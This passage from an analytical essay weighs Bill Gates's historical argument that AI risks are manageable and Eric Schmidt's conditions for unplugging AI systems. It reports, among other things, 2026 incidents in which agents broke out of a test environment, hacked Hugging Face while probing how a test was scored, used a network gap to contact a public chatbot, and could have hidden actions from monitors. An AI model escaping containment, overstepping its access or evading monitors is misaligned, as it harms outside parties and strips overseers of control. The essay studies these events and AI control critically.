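Gates's 2023 complaint that a pause would not solve the challenges does not apply to this proposal, because the prohibition would last until somebody had solved them. The difficulty he saw in applying a pause globally would be greater, since countries would have to keep to the agreement for years rather than six months. Schmidt's objection would also remain unless China accepted the same prohibition and America could check that China was complying.

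## July 2023: Gates's argument from past innovations

On 11 July 2023 Gates, in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, made his case for optimism at length, and he rested most of it on history. He did not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Earlier innovations, such as cars, personal computers and the internet, brought new threats.
2. People got those threats under control and ended up better off.
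3. The problems that AI causes resemble those earlier threats.
4. So people can get the problems that AI causes under control too.

His main example was the car. The first crash came soon after the first cars, but instead of banning cars, governments brought in speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and laws against drunk driving. Gates thought AI in 2023 was roughly where motoring had been before speed limits and seat belts. In his last sentence, he said the best reason to believe people can manage the risks is that "we have done it before".

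Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. The second is mostly true of his examples, as long as "under control" means something modest, since road crashes still kill more than a million people a year. Most of the difficulty lies in the third, because two things can be alike in many ways without sharing the features that made one of them manageable. Cars were manageable because crashes are frequent, visible and small relative to society. Police can find the driver, engineers can examine the wreck, and a legislature that sets the wrong speed limit can change it the following year. The history of cars is evidence about an AI risk only to the extent that the risk shares these features.

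### Deepfakes and cyberattacks

Gates discussed five risks, beginning with misinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fake audio and video. A parent might get a voice message that sounds like their kidnapped child and demands $1,000 within ten minutes. A fake video of a candidate robbing a bank might spread on the morning of an election, hours before anyone could disprove it. Gates pointed out that lies are much older than computers, but his most useful precedent was the email scam in which a Nigerian prince promises a fortune in return for a credit card number. People fell for it for years before most of them became suspicious of such emails. He expected them to become suspicious of video in the same way, with help from software that detects fakes and from laws on which deepfakes are legal and how to label them.

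The precedent fits everyday fraud fairly well. But people learned to recognize the Nigerian prince scam because the emails kept coming and ignoring them was harmless. A parent who ignores a real kidnapper may lose a child. Voters see the fake video of the bank robbery once, on the day they vote. A country can usually recover from one bad election at the next, so people can still learn from this kind of harm. Suspicion also does harm, because once everybody knows how easy it is to fake a video, a politician who really was filmed taking a bribe can call the recording a fake.

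The second risk was attacks on people and governments. Hackers look for flaws in software by trying one possible weakness after another, and security experts do the same to fix the flaws first. AI speeds up the search for both. It can also collect details about a person's job and friends to make phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, more convincing. Gates wanted security teams to have the latest tools before criminals could exploit the flaws. This gave him a new argument against a pause, which was that security teams should not have to wait while criminals kept making new tools.

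For that argument to work, Gates needed to show that defenders gain more than attackers from each new model. That may be true of software flaws, but he did not argue for it. The pause would have stopped only the training of models beyond GPT-4, which very few criminals could have done themselves. Criminals depended on what companies released, so a pause would have kept the next generation of models from attackers as well as defenders.

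Gates also feared an arms race in AI cyberweapons, and he looked to nuclear weapons for a precedent. He credited the non-proliferation regime, the treaties and inspections that limit which countries have nuclear weapons, with preventing all-out nuclear war. He suggested that governments consider creating a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections.

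This is his weakest precedent. The world came closest to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, six years before countries began signing the non-proliferation treaty, and fear of retaliation and luck probably each did at least as much as the treaty to keep the peace afterwards. Henshall (2023), in *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, took Gates to mean that states had prevented arms races in the past, but states did not prevent the nuclear one. Bostrom had observed in *Existential Risks* (2002) that the race between America and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it. An AI agency would also have to inspect software, which is difficult for the reasons Schmidt and his co-authors described in 2021.

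Gates mentioned bioterrorism only briefly, in his argument against a pause, and gave no precedent for it. A precedent would perhaps have been more reassuring for bioterrorism than for any other danger in the essay.

### Jobs, bias and homework

Gates expected AI to affect jobs about as much as the personal computer had, and less than the Industrial Revolution. Word processors had changed office work without eliminating it, and employers and employees had adapted. He thought AI would at first help people do their jobs more efficiently, and that people would always be needed to teach, nurse and care for the elderly. Some workers would need retraining and support, which he saw as a task for governments and businesses.

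A word processor takes over the typing but leaves the typist's boss to decide what the letter should say. Gates himself predicted that AI would write people's emails and manage their inboxes, which is much closer to the boss's job. Comparing AI to the word processor therefore works only while there is plenty of thinking that machines do badly. Gates later dropped the comparison for this reason, telling Axios in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) that earlier transitions took generations and produced new work for human minds.

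Gates's 2023 essay included a counterexample. He wanted governments to avoid the kind of disruption that Americans suffered as manufacturing jobs declined. That decline was slow, economists could measure it while it happened, and retraining was an obvious remedy. If America still managed it badly, it is a precedent against his argument.

The fourth risk was that AI makes things up and repeats people's prejudices. Gates attributed both problems to the way language models use patterns learned from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, with little grasp of what the words are about. A model trained mostly on text about male doctors will tend to describe a doctor as a man. If someone corrects a model, it may reply that it "mistyped", although it never typed anything, because people often write that when corrected.

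Gates compared a biased model to a person who knows that they tend to picture doctors as men and makes an effort not to, and he hoped developers could build similar reasoning into models. He mentioned work on bias at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in America, and he wanted users to check models' output. Some researchers thought models would always produce made-up facts, but Gates disagreed and called OpenAI's work on the problem promising. He cited no earlier innovation on either problem. He may have been right about made-up facts, but this was a technical forecast, and the history of cars has no bearing on it.

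Henshall noticed that Gates did not discuss the workers in Kenya whom a contractor had paid less than two dollars an hour to work on OpenAI's systems. Henshall also noticed that Gates left out the lawsuits from writers, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, who accused OpenAI and Meta of training models on their books without permission. Courts and legislatures have long dealt with low pay and disputed copying, so these problems suit Gates's argument unusually well, and it is odd that he omitted them.

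The last risk was that students would let AI do their writing and never learn to write. In the 1970s and 1980s, some mathematics teachers feared that calculators would keep students from learning arithmetic, while others used calculators to spend more time on the reasoning behind it. Gates quoted Cherie Shields, an English teacher whose students used ChatGPT for outlines and for comments on their drafts. He also suggested that teachers have AI write articles and ask students to check the facts. He admitted that educational software mostly helped students who were already motivated, and could therefore widen the gap between them and other students.

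The calculator's arrival in classrooms is Gates's best precedent. The harm builds up slowly, teachers can see it, and a school that makes the wrong choice can change its rules next term. But a student with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do. An essay is supposed to make the student decide what to think, and an AI model can do that for them too. Schools probably have more to rethink than they did in 1980, though they also have time to do it.

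### Setting AI against AI

History was the first of three themes that Gates said he would return to. The second was that AI can help to manage many of the problems it causes. Intel had built a deepfake detector, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was working on ways to tell whether someone had manipulated a recording. Gates expected a cycle in which one side finds a way to detect fakes, the other gets round it, and the first side tries again. "It won't be a perfect success," he wrote, "but we won't be helpless either." The third theme was that governments would have to adapt old laws and pass new ones, as they had when fraud moved online.

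How well this works depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same technology. Defenders have an advantage with software flaws because a company can search its own code before releasing it and then send one repair to every customer. With deepfakes, a forger who gets hold of the detector has the advantage, since they can keep altering a video until it passes.

Disease is harder to defend against. AI might design a vaccine as quickly as a terrorist's model designs a virus, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of people while the virus spread by itself. Bostrom warned that defence might not keep pace with offence in biology. He cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice and accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all of the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

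The idea of using AI to manage AI's risks is partly circular when the risk is loss of control. Henshall compared Gates's thinking with that of OpenAI, which had just announced a "superalignment" team to develop AI that would help people control systems much smarter than themselves. Such an AI is useful only if people can trust it, but they want its help because they don't know whether they can trust very capable AI. They might start with a weak system they understand well, use it to check a slightly stronger one, and repeat the process with stronger systems. That could work, but the history of deepfake detectors doesn't show that it will.

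Henshall also pointed out that Gates still owned part of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune. Gates could therefore benefit financially if people accepted his theory that the remedy for AI's problems is largely more AI. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

### The question Gates left out

Gates opened the essay by asking what happens to people who lose their jobs to a machine, whether AI could affect an election, and what would happen if a future AI decided it didn't need humans and wanted to get rid of them. He called these questions fair and said there was good reason to think that "we can deal with them", because people had controlled the threats from major innovations before.

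A few paragraphs later he dropped the third question, saying he would discuss only risks that were already present or soon would be, and not what happens when somebody builds an AI that can learn any subject or task. He listed some questions such a machine would raise, including whether anyone should build it, but did not answer them. He then said thinking about long-term risks should not come at the expense of more immediate ones. The passage is about 85 words long, in an essay of more than 2,000.

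Gates was entitled to leave out the long-term risks, and he was open about doing so. Henshall was right that this did not prove he took them lightly, since he had signed the extinction statement six weeks before. But the title refers to "the risks of AI", and Gates promises in the opening that precedent will help with all three questions. The essay gives no reason not to worry about loss of control, though a reader could easily finish it believing that it did. In March, Gates had at least argued that recent advances had not made that danger more urgent.

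The line he drew between present and future AI was also less clear than he suggested. He called the systems of 2023 "purpose-built", a poor description of the one that had passed his biology exam without special preparation, even if it could not learn every subject or task.

### Choosing the precedents

Even for the five risks he did discuss, the argument depends on which past cases it includes. Cars, computers, calculators and the internet are all technologies that people in rich countries use every day and would not give up, so a list of such technologies will contain few failures.

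Engines that burn fossil fuels were also a major innovation, and they brought the threat of climate change, which scientists have understood for decades but governments have not got under control. Gates knows this, since he said in 2013 that humanity should deal with the climate before worrying about AI. The failure to control climate change shows that societies can understand a danger, know many of the remedies and still do too little for a long time, though a single case doesn't refute the claim that they often cope.

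The history of the car is less comforting than Gates's account of it. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, although doctors already knew that lead was a poison. It damaged children's brains all over the world, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. Governments eventually managed this threat by banning the fuel. Gates is right that "we didn't ban cars", but managing a technology has often included banning some version of it. His precedents therefore give him no general argument against banning some kinds of AI.

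### When there is no second attempt

In most of Gates's examples, people did something, got hurt and then made a rule. Bostrom had argued in 2002 that this method cannot work for every danger. He distinguished endurable risks, which people can recover from or learn to live with, from terminal ones, which destroy their victims or cripple them permanently. He called a risk existential if it is terminal for all of humanity.

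Bostrom thought people had learned to handle risk by trial and error, through repeated disasters such as epidemics, earthquakes, the world wars and car accidents. He concluded that we "cannot necessarily rely on" the institutions and attitudes that came from that experience when the danger is existential, because nobody would be left to learn the lesson. People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before anything had gone wrong.

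Humanity could survive nearly all the harms Gates discussed in July 2023. After a stolen election, a wave of fraud or a generation of students writing poor essays, people could still pass laws in response. Bostrom's objection therefore does little to weaken Gates's essay within the limits he set for it, except for the sentence on bioterrorism. The objection is much stronger against anyone who uses the same precedents to dismiss the fear of losing control of a superintelligence.

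A defender of Gates's argument could reply that people have sometimes assessed a danger in advance. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they calculated whether it could. Bostrom counts that test as the first human-made existential risk, since a danger can be real relative to what people know at the time even if it later proves physically impossible. This case is a better precedent for advanced AI than the seat belt. But the physicists had a good theory of nuclear reactions, and there is no comparable theory for predicting what a superintelligence would do.

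### Ten successes and the eleventh

How much confidence should a record of success give us? The following example is the author's own, and the number of cases is invented. Suppose that societies have faced ten dangerous innovations and managed all ten. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of success on the next attempt. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, it is

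(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If ten out of ten past innovations went well, Laplace's rule of succession gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of going well. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8 per cent, that it goes wrong.

The rule assumes that, before the first attempt, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each success then makes high rates more likely and low rates less likely. After ten successes in a row, the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely each now is, is 11/12. This is the same as the success rate we would get by adding one success and one failure to the record. We would need 98 successes in a row to bring the chance of failure on the next attempt down to 1 in 100.

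The chance of success is lower for several risks together. If Gates's five risks counted as five new attempts, the chance of managing all of them would be 11/16, leaving a nearly one in three chance of failing to manage at least one.

These figures shouldn't be used as forecasts, because the rule treats all innovations as random draws from the same group and ignores everything else we know about them. Laplace applied it to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and remarked that anyone who understood the movements of the heavens should be far more confident than the rule suggested. What we know about an AI system could likewise make us more confident than 11/12 or much less, but our confidence would then be based on that knowledge rather than on the ten successes. Even ten successes out of ten are a weak reason for confidence when the eleventh case might kill a billion people.

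The record is even weaker evidence about extinction, because survivors cannot have observed the extinction of their own species. In their 2005 paper *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that cosmic catastrophes are very rare, since any observer, however lucky, will find that their own species has survived so far.

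The error can be large. In another invented example, 1,000 planets have intelligent life, and each has an even chance of suffering a great catastrophe, which one species in ten survives. Then 500 species escape the catastrophe and 50 live through it. Of the 550 left to study their history, only 50 will find a catastrophe, so they will put the risk at about 9 per cent when it was really 50. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) introduced a measure of this bias, "anthropic overconfidence", which is the true risk divided by the apparent one, or about 5.5 in this example. If the catastrophe left no survivors, every remaining species would find no catastrophe in its past, however high the real risk had been.

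Having survived is poor evidence that extinction is unlikely, though this does not show that it is likely. The bias affects smaller disasters much less, because they leave plenty of witnesses. If new technologies regularly killed hundreds of millions of people, we would know. The record Gates cited is therefore some evidence about the risks he discussed, but almost none about extinction, which he left out. In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom made the related point that humanity's long survival of volcanoes and asteroids gives no strong reason for optimism about dangers of its own making, because it has no such record with them.

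### Speed and autonomy

Learning from accidents takes time. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but Congress did not pass a national car safety law until 1966. Gates accepted that AI was moving faster than this, writing that it was changing too quickly for anyone to be sure what would happen next and that "we need to move fast". If lawmakers spend five years on a rule for one generation of models, the rule may cover products that nobody uses anymore.

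Bhide (2024), who has written about how innovations spread through an economy, denied that AI was developing unusually fast. He argued that it is more like telephones and vaccines than nuclear weapons, because telephones and vaccines took a long time to develop and involved enormous numbers of people with nobody directing them. If he is right, societies will have time to adjust, as they did before.

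He has a good point about jobs. An insurance company can't reorganise itself every time a laboratory releases a model, so AI's effects on employment may lag well behind its abilities. The point is much weaker for misuse, because a single terrorist group with a sufficiently capable model could do harm without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

Cars also have no goals of their own, unlike the AI that Gates left out of his essay. Speed limits restrain drivers, who fear fines and prison. A machine that pursued its own goals might try to work around its rules, and it might succeed if it were much cleverer than the people who wrote them. Fortune (2024) quoted Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he was not very optimistic because he knew of no case in which less intelligent things controlled more intelligent ones.

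That may be too strong. Voters control officials who understand policy better than they do, and shareholders can dismiss a brilliant chief executive. But the official and the executive have human needs, are only somewhat cleverer than the people they answer to, and are subject to the same police. It is an open question whether such arrangements would survive a much larger gap in intelligence, and the precedents in Gates's essay cannot answer it.

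### What the precedents do support

Gates's argument seems stronger as a reply to people who think no government could ever keep up with a technology this powerful. Societies with no earlier experience of cars invented the driving test, and they adapted fraud laws written for paper documents to cover online fraud. These institutions did not exist when the threats appeared, and the people who built them often had to overcome opposition from powerful companies. The ability to build institutions may carry over to AI even if no single precedent closely resembles it.

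Many of AI's early harms are small, which also helps. Regulators who learn to deal with voice fraud and biased software will gain staff, legal powers and some understanding of how the systems work, all of which they may need when worse problems arise. On this view, dealing with immediate risks is partly practice for later ones, and Gates's decision to start with the immediate risks makes more sense than his critics might admit.

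But this defence is much stronger support for the claim that people *could* manage AI than for the claim that they *will*. Gates's title and last sentence concern what people can do, yet he offered them as grounds for optimism about what would happen. His list of tasks for governments and companies fits the weaker claim, that people could manage AI, since nobody would need to hurry if success were already likely. Some of the tasks were definite enough to check, such as labelling deepfakes and telling customers when they are talking to a machine. Others were too vague to check, such as his request that AI companies work "safely and responsibly", which every one of them would say it already does.

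Gates's own pandemic warning is an example of how the world may not prepare for a risk even when it can. He warned in 2015 that the world was not ready for a pandemic, and it was well able to make the preparations he had in mind. In January 2026 he wrote that there would have been dramatically less suffering from Covid "if we had prepared properly" (Fortune, 2026).

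## 2023 to 2025: Schmidt's conditions for switching AI systems off

Three months after Gates published his essay, Schmidt proposed a remedy for the danger that the essay had left out. Martinez (2023) reported in *Former CEO and Chairman of Google Eric Schmidt Talks AI* that he discussed AI at Harvard with Graham Allison, a professor of government, on 11 October 2023. Nikola, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, transcribed part of a Harvard talk that was probably the same one. In that talk, Schmidt said that in the years after AGI, computers would start talking to each other, probably in a language people could not understand, and would rapidly become more intelligent. "We're going to unplug them all," he said.

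Schmidt illustrated the danger with an evil person who tells a computer to learn everything and to try really hard. The computer learns French, science and politics. Eventually it learns about electricity, decides it needs more, and hacks into a hospital to take the hospital's supply. The scenario hardly depends on malice, since a careless student could give the same instruction with the same result. In 2016 Schmidt had reassured people that no researcher wanted a dystopia, but he was now making much the same argument about resources as Bostrom.

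Schmidt thought people were safe as long as a system was not "learning on its own", by which he meant recursive self-improvement without human direction after the first instruction. He expected governments to respond with serious regulation once this self-improvement began.

### From Harvard to ABC

Schmidt gave his fullest account in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview with Nathan Gardels that Noema published on 21 May 2024. He described three developments. Models would be able to take in unlimited amounts of text, so people could feed each answer back in and ask for the next step. Agents, which he described as language models that can learn something new, would form hypotheses and test them. Anyone would be able to get working software by asking for it. He said that millions of agents would eventually work together, and that some people believed they would develop their own language.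 "Pull the plug?" Schmidt asked. He said that agents communicating in ways humans do not understand would be "the limit, in my view". He expected this new world within five years.

Several news sites, including Dnevnik.ba and the Balkan site Mondo, presented these words as new in September 2026. Mondo's article, which credits the Times of India, contains the same three developments, thousand-step recipes for solving scientific problems and passage about a private language. It also connects Schmidt's advice with an Anthropic researcher's resignation that month, as if he were responding to the same events. Because of the wrong date, a reader of Mondo would think his five years end in September 2031 rather than May 2029.

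Schmidt gave similar advice in an interview to the Sydney Dialogue, a security conference, according to ChannelNews' undated report *Ex-Google Boss Says We Will Need To ‘Unplug’ AI*. He said AI systems were still under human control, but "when they're doing their own thing, we unplug them."

On 15 December 2024, Schmidt told ABC's *This Week* that people would eventually tell a computer to learn everything and do everything. "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it," he said, as quoted in Confino's (2024) *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*. When the interviewer, George Stephanopoulos, raised the possibility that a sufficiently capable system might resist being shut down, Schmidt replied that "we better have somebody with the hand on the plug".

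### The answer to Bengio

In April 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern AI, told the TED conference that laboratories should stop developing autonomous AI agents. Bilawal Sidhu asked Schmidt about this on 11 April, the recording date given in *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025). According to Coconote's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, Schmidt called Bengio's concerns "very legitimate" but wanted guardrails rather than a halt, because stopping things "in a globally competitive market doesn't really work".

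Schmidt asked the audience to imagine themselves as agents working together in English until one decides that a computer language would be more efficient. He said people should unplug the agents at that point, because observers could no longer tell whether they were doing "something really bad or really amazing". He said the industry would also want to unplug systems that improve themselves recursively beyond human control, have direct access to weapons, or move themselves to other computers or reproduce without permission.

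Schmidt's condition for switching off self-improving systems changed over this period. In 2023 he placed the danger point at the start of self-improvement. In December 2024 he treated the mere ability to self-improve as a reason, but only to "seriously think" about unplugging a system. By April 2025 he was talking about self-improvement "which you can't control". He was speaking off the cuff each time and may not have intended the differences, but an engineer would have to choose between them. The December 2024 version would stop a system before it had done anything, while the April 2025 version might stop it only after people had lost control, when it may be too late.

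Schmidt returned to Harvard on 1 December 2025 and told the audience that somebody would have to raise their hand and say, "We just went too far," according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). He added that people had not agreed on how far was too far.

### What would set off a shutdown

A trigger is useful only if someone can recognise it and someone has the power to act on it. Schmidt mostly did not specify who these people would be, so the answers in the table are largely inferences from how companies and armies run such systems.

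| Trigger | What would people observe? | Who would observe it? | Who could order the shutdown? | What would be a false alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use a language people cannot follow | Messages that neither staff nor monitoring software can translate | The company running the agents, if it records their messages | That company, but only for its own agents | Agents abbreviating to save time |
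| A system improves itself beyond human control | Changes to the system that nobody approved or can explain | The developer's researchers | The developer's executives, or a government with the legal power | An automated training run that goes unexpectedly well |
| A system gets direct access to weapons | A link that lets it fire without a person's approval | The armed forces or their contractors | A military commander or a minister | A simulation, or a link that only gives advice |
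| A system copies itself without permission | Its files leaving the network, or copies running that nobody started | Security staff, or the owner of the receiving computer | The developer for the original, and each computer's owner for a copy | A backup that an engineer forgot to record |
| A system is "doing their own thing" | Actions outside the assigned task | The developer, or whoever the actions harm | The developer | A surprising but harmless way of doing the task |

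The language trigger has already produced a well-known false alarm. In 2017 Facebook's researchers trained chatbots to negotiate with each other, and the bots drifted from English into a repetitive shorthand. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to make them stick to English, but newspapers reported that they had shut the bots down in alarm. The trigger can also miss a real danger, since agents can plan something harmful in clear English and go unnoticed if nobody reads what they write.

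Unauthorised copying is probably the easiest trigger to define, because a company can keep a record of the copies it permitted. But the company has to detect the copying during the attempt, because unplugging the original won't stop a copy that is already running on somebody else's computer.

The weapons trigger is in some tension with Schmidt's earlier remarks about war. At TED in 2025 he endorsed the American military's Directive 3000.09, which he took to require meaningful human control, and he called systems outside human control "a line we can't cross". The directive sets a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In October 2023, according to Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023), he said war with AI would move so fast that "you don't have time for a human in the loop". He may have been predicting in 2023 what armies would do and saying in 2025 what they should do.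 If he was right both times, an army that keeps people in charge risks losing to one that does not, and generals will be tempted to give up human control deliberately.

Even an accurate monitor would produce many false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, one session a year is dangerous, and the monitor always catches it but also flags one harmless session in a thousand. The company will get about 36,500 false alarms for every real one. Its staff will want to investigate before they unplug anything, which takes time, and after a few months they may investigate less carefully.

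### Who should decide

Schmidt said on ABC that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions". He credited the view to Henry Kissinger, who had felt strongly that the future of intelligence should not be left to people like Schmidt. In 2023 Schmidt had told Harvard that AI could enable massive loss of life if nobody constrained the leading companies and their financial incentives did not match human values. He thought governments would have to lead.

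There is a good economic argument for this view. It makes sense to stop a system when the chance of harm times the size of the harm exceeds the cost of stopping. In an invented example where stopping costs $10 million and the possible harm is $10 billion, the threshold is a one in a thousand chance of harm. Stopping at that threshold is sensible even though 999 in every thousand shutdowns will turn out to have been unnecessary. But a company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm will wait until the chance reaches one in a hundred. A company has this reason to wait too long whenever other people would bear part of the harm, so outsiders have a reason to want a say even if everyone at the company is honest.

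In May 2024, Schmidt told Noema that things would be "fine" as long as AI companies were well-run and Western, with shareholders and a fear of lawsuits. By December he feared that competition would lead one of them to skip its safety tests, and he said that people would discover this only afterwards. Fear of lawsuits is of limited use against a disaster that would bankrupt the company, because it cannot lose more than it has.

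Schmidt preferred to have private firms check developers' work, using AI to examine other AI, because people alone could not keep up. A new model might contain knowledge that nobody would think to ask about. On ABC he proposed building a second system to monitor the first. This works only if people can trust the second system, a problem OpenAI's superalignment plan also faced in 2023. The proposal also doesn't specify who would act on the second system's warning. Schmidt usually says that "we" will unplug the machines or that "somebody" should have a hand on the plug, and he has not named an official or body with the power to give the order. Confino noted that America had no federal AI regulation at the time, and that California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed strict reporting requirements on developers.

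### Obstacles to pulling the plug

Schmidt himself identified one obstacle in the 2024 interview when he said there would be no single day when people realised what had happened, because the systems' abilities would build up month by month. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up AI research a great deal while people still direct it. If machines did a fifth of a laboratory's research and their share rose by two percentage points a month, they would be doing four-fifths of it after two and a half years, and nobody would be able to say in which month the laboratory had gone too far.

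A limit can still work if someone sets it in advance. Nothing special happens to a car at 70 miles an hour, but police can enforce a limit of 70 because a government chose that number. For self-improving AI, someone would have to choose a measure, such as the share of changes to a model that no person has reviewed, and stop the system when it reached a set level. That level would be somewhat arbitrary, and companies would argue about it, but they could do so before a system reached it.

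Switching AI systems off also gets harder as they spread. Schmidt told Noema that once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they go immediately to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He expected that the most powerful computers would eventually sit on a few army bases, surrounded by barbed wire and machine guns, where turning them off should be fairly simple. But he expected training to become cheaper, which would put capable systems in many more hands. In October 2023, three months after Gates had called AI's risks manageable, Schmidt predicted that this would create a "proliferation problem" and that the "systems will not be manageable", as Martinez reported.

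Competition is the most awkward obstacle for Schmidt, because he had used it against Bengio. If stopping does not work in a competitive market, a company that unplugs its best system will fall behind too. Schmidt could answer that his proposal requires companies to give up far less, since he wants to stop particular systems after a warning, while Bengio wanted everyone to give up a whole class of products. That is true of a minor fault that engineers can fix in a week, but much less true of recursive self-improvement, because a company that stops there gives up its lead when it is most valuable.

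Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it withdrew the promise in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused alone, less careful rivals might set the pace. The closest Schmidt came to a solution was a "no-surprise rule", under which America and China would tell each other before training something completely new. The rule would give each country warning of what the other was doing, but would not require either to stop.

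### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that Fortune (2026) did not name. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before OpenAI, which could switch the agents off, knew it had a reason to do so.

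In an August report on its investigation, METR said that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This resembles Schmidt's story about the hospital, with information in place of electricity, but only his loosest condition, that systems are "doing their own thing", clearly applied. METR could follow the agents' communications well enough to judge their aims, so a private language was not the problem. The breakout came closest to his condition about systems that move themselves elsewhere, though the agents could attack other companies' computers without copying themselves there.

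On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to strengthen the training environments and extend the monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources into safety. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

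Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributed the pause to both the attack and early evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Astra had played no part in the July attack, and OpenAI had already decided to slow Astra's release. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

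The second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an OpenAI research model was supposed to find information about a person using only stored web pages. When its searches failed, it used a gap in the network restrictions to request help from a public chatbot. An automatic safety switch did not go off, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) said that the "kill switch failed", which is true of the automatic switch. People could still stop the model, so this was not a full loss of control, but two and a half hours would be a long time if the model had been doing something worse.

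OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reported that the company also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the model's behaviour. The wider pause became public on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing earlier incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

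Reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October. The 11 days in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* start from the day of the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause afterwards, so it may have been shorter.

These pauses count against the idea that no company can stop on its own. OpenAI stopped twice without a government order, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). But the pauses were short and partial, and a company that has just accidentally hacked outsiders has commercial reasons to fix its security anyway, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year because its best model had started improving itself.

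OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again, a decision Schmidt's conditions do not cover. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. It barred the models in training from the internet. It announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after the event, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but neither organisation had verified the repairs.

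## March 2025: deterring superintelligence projects by threat of sabotage

Schmidt often said that somebody should have a hand on the plug, but he didn't say who. In March 2025 he suggested a rival government in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which supplies AI laboratories with training data. They argued that if one country tried to dominate the others by building a superintelligence, the others would sabotage the project. A country that expected this would have much less reason to start.

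The three called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. They presented the idea as new, writing "We introduce the concept" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### Why rivals would object either way

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, if America built a superintelligence and kept control of it, the system could undermine the security of America's rivals. If America lost control, it could undermine the security of every state, including America. China therefore has a reason to interfere in both cases, and its planners can agree that they don't want America to build a superintelligence even if they disagree about whether anyone could control one.

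The first half of this dilemma depends on what a state could do with a superintelligence it controlled. Nuclear peace relies on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, using missiles hidden in submarines or moved around on trucks. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagined AI that could track submarines, find mobile launchers or design an effective missile defence. A country with such inventions could attack without fearing retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubted that Russia, for example, would be reassured by an American promise never to do so, since the next president might not keep it even if the current one meant it.

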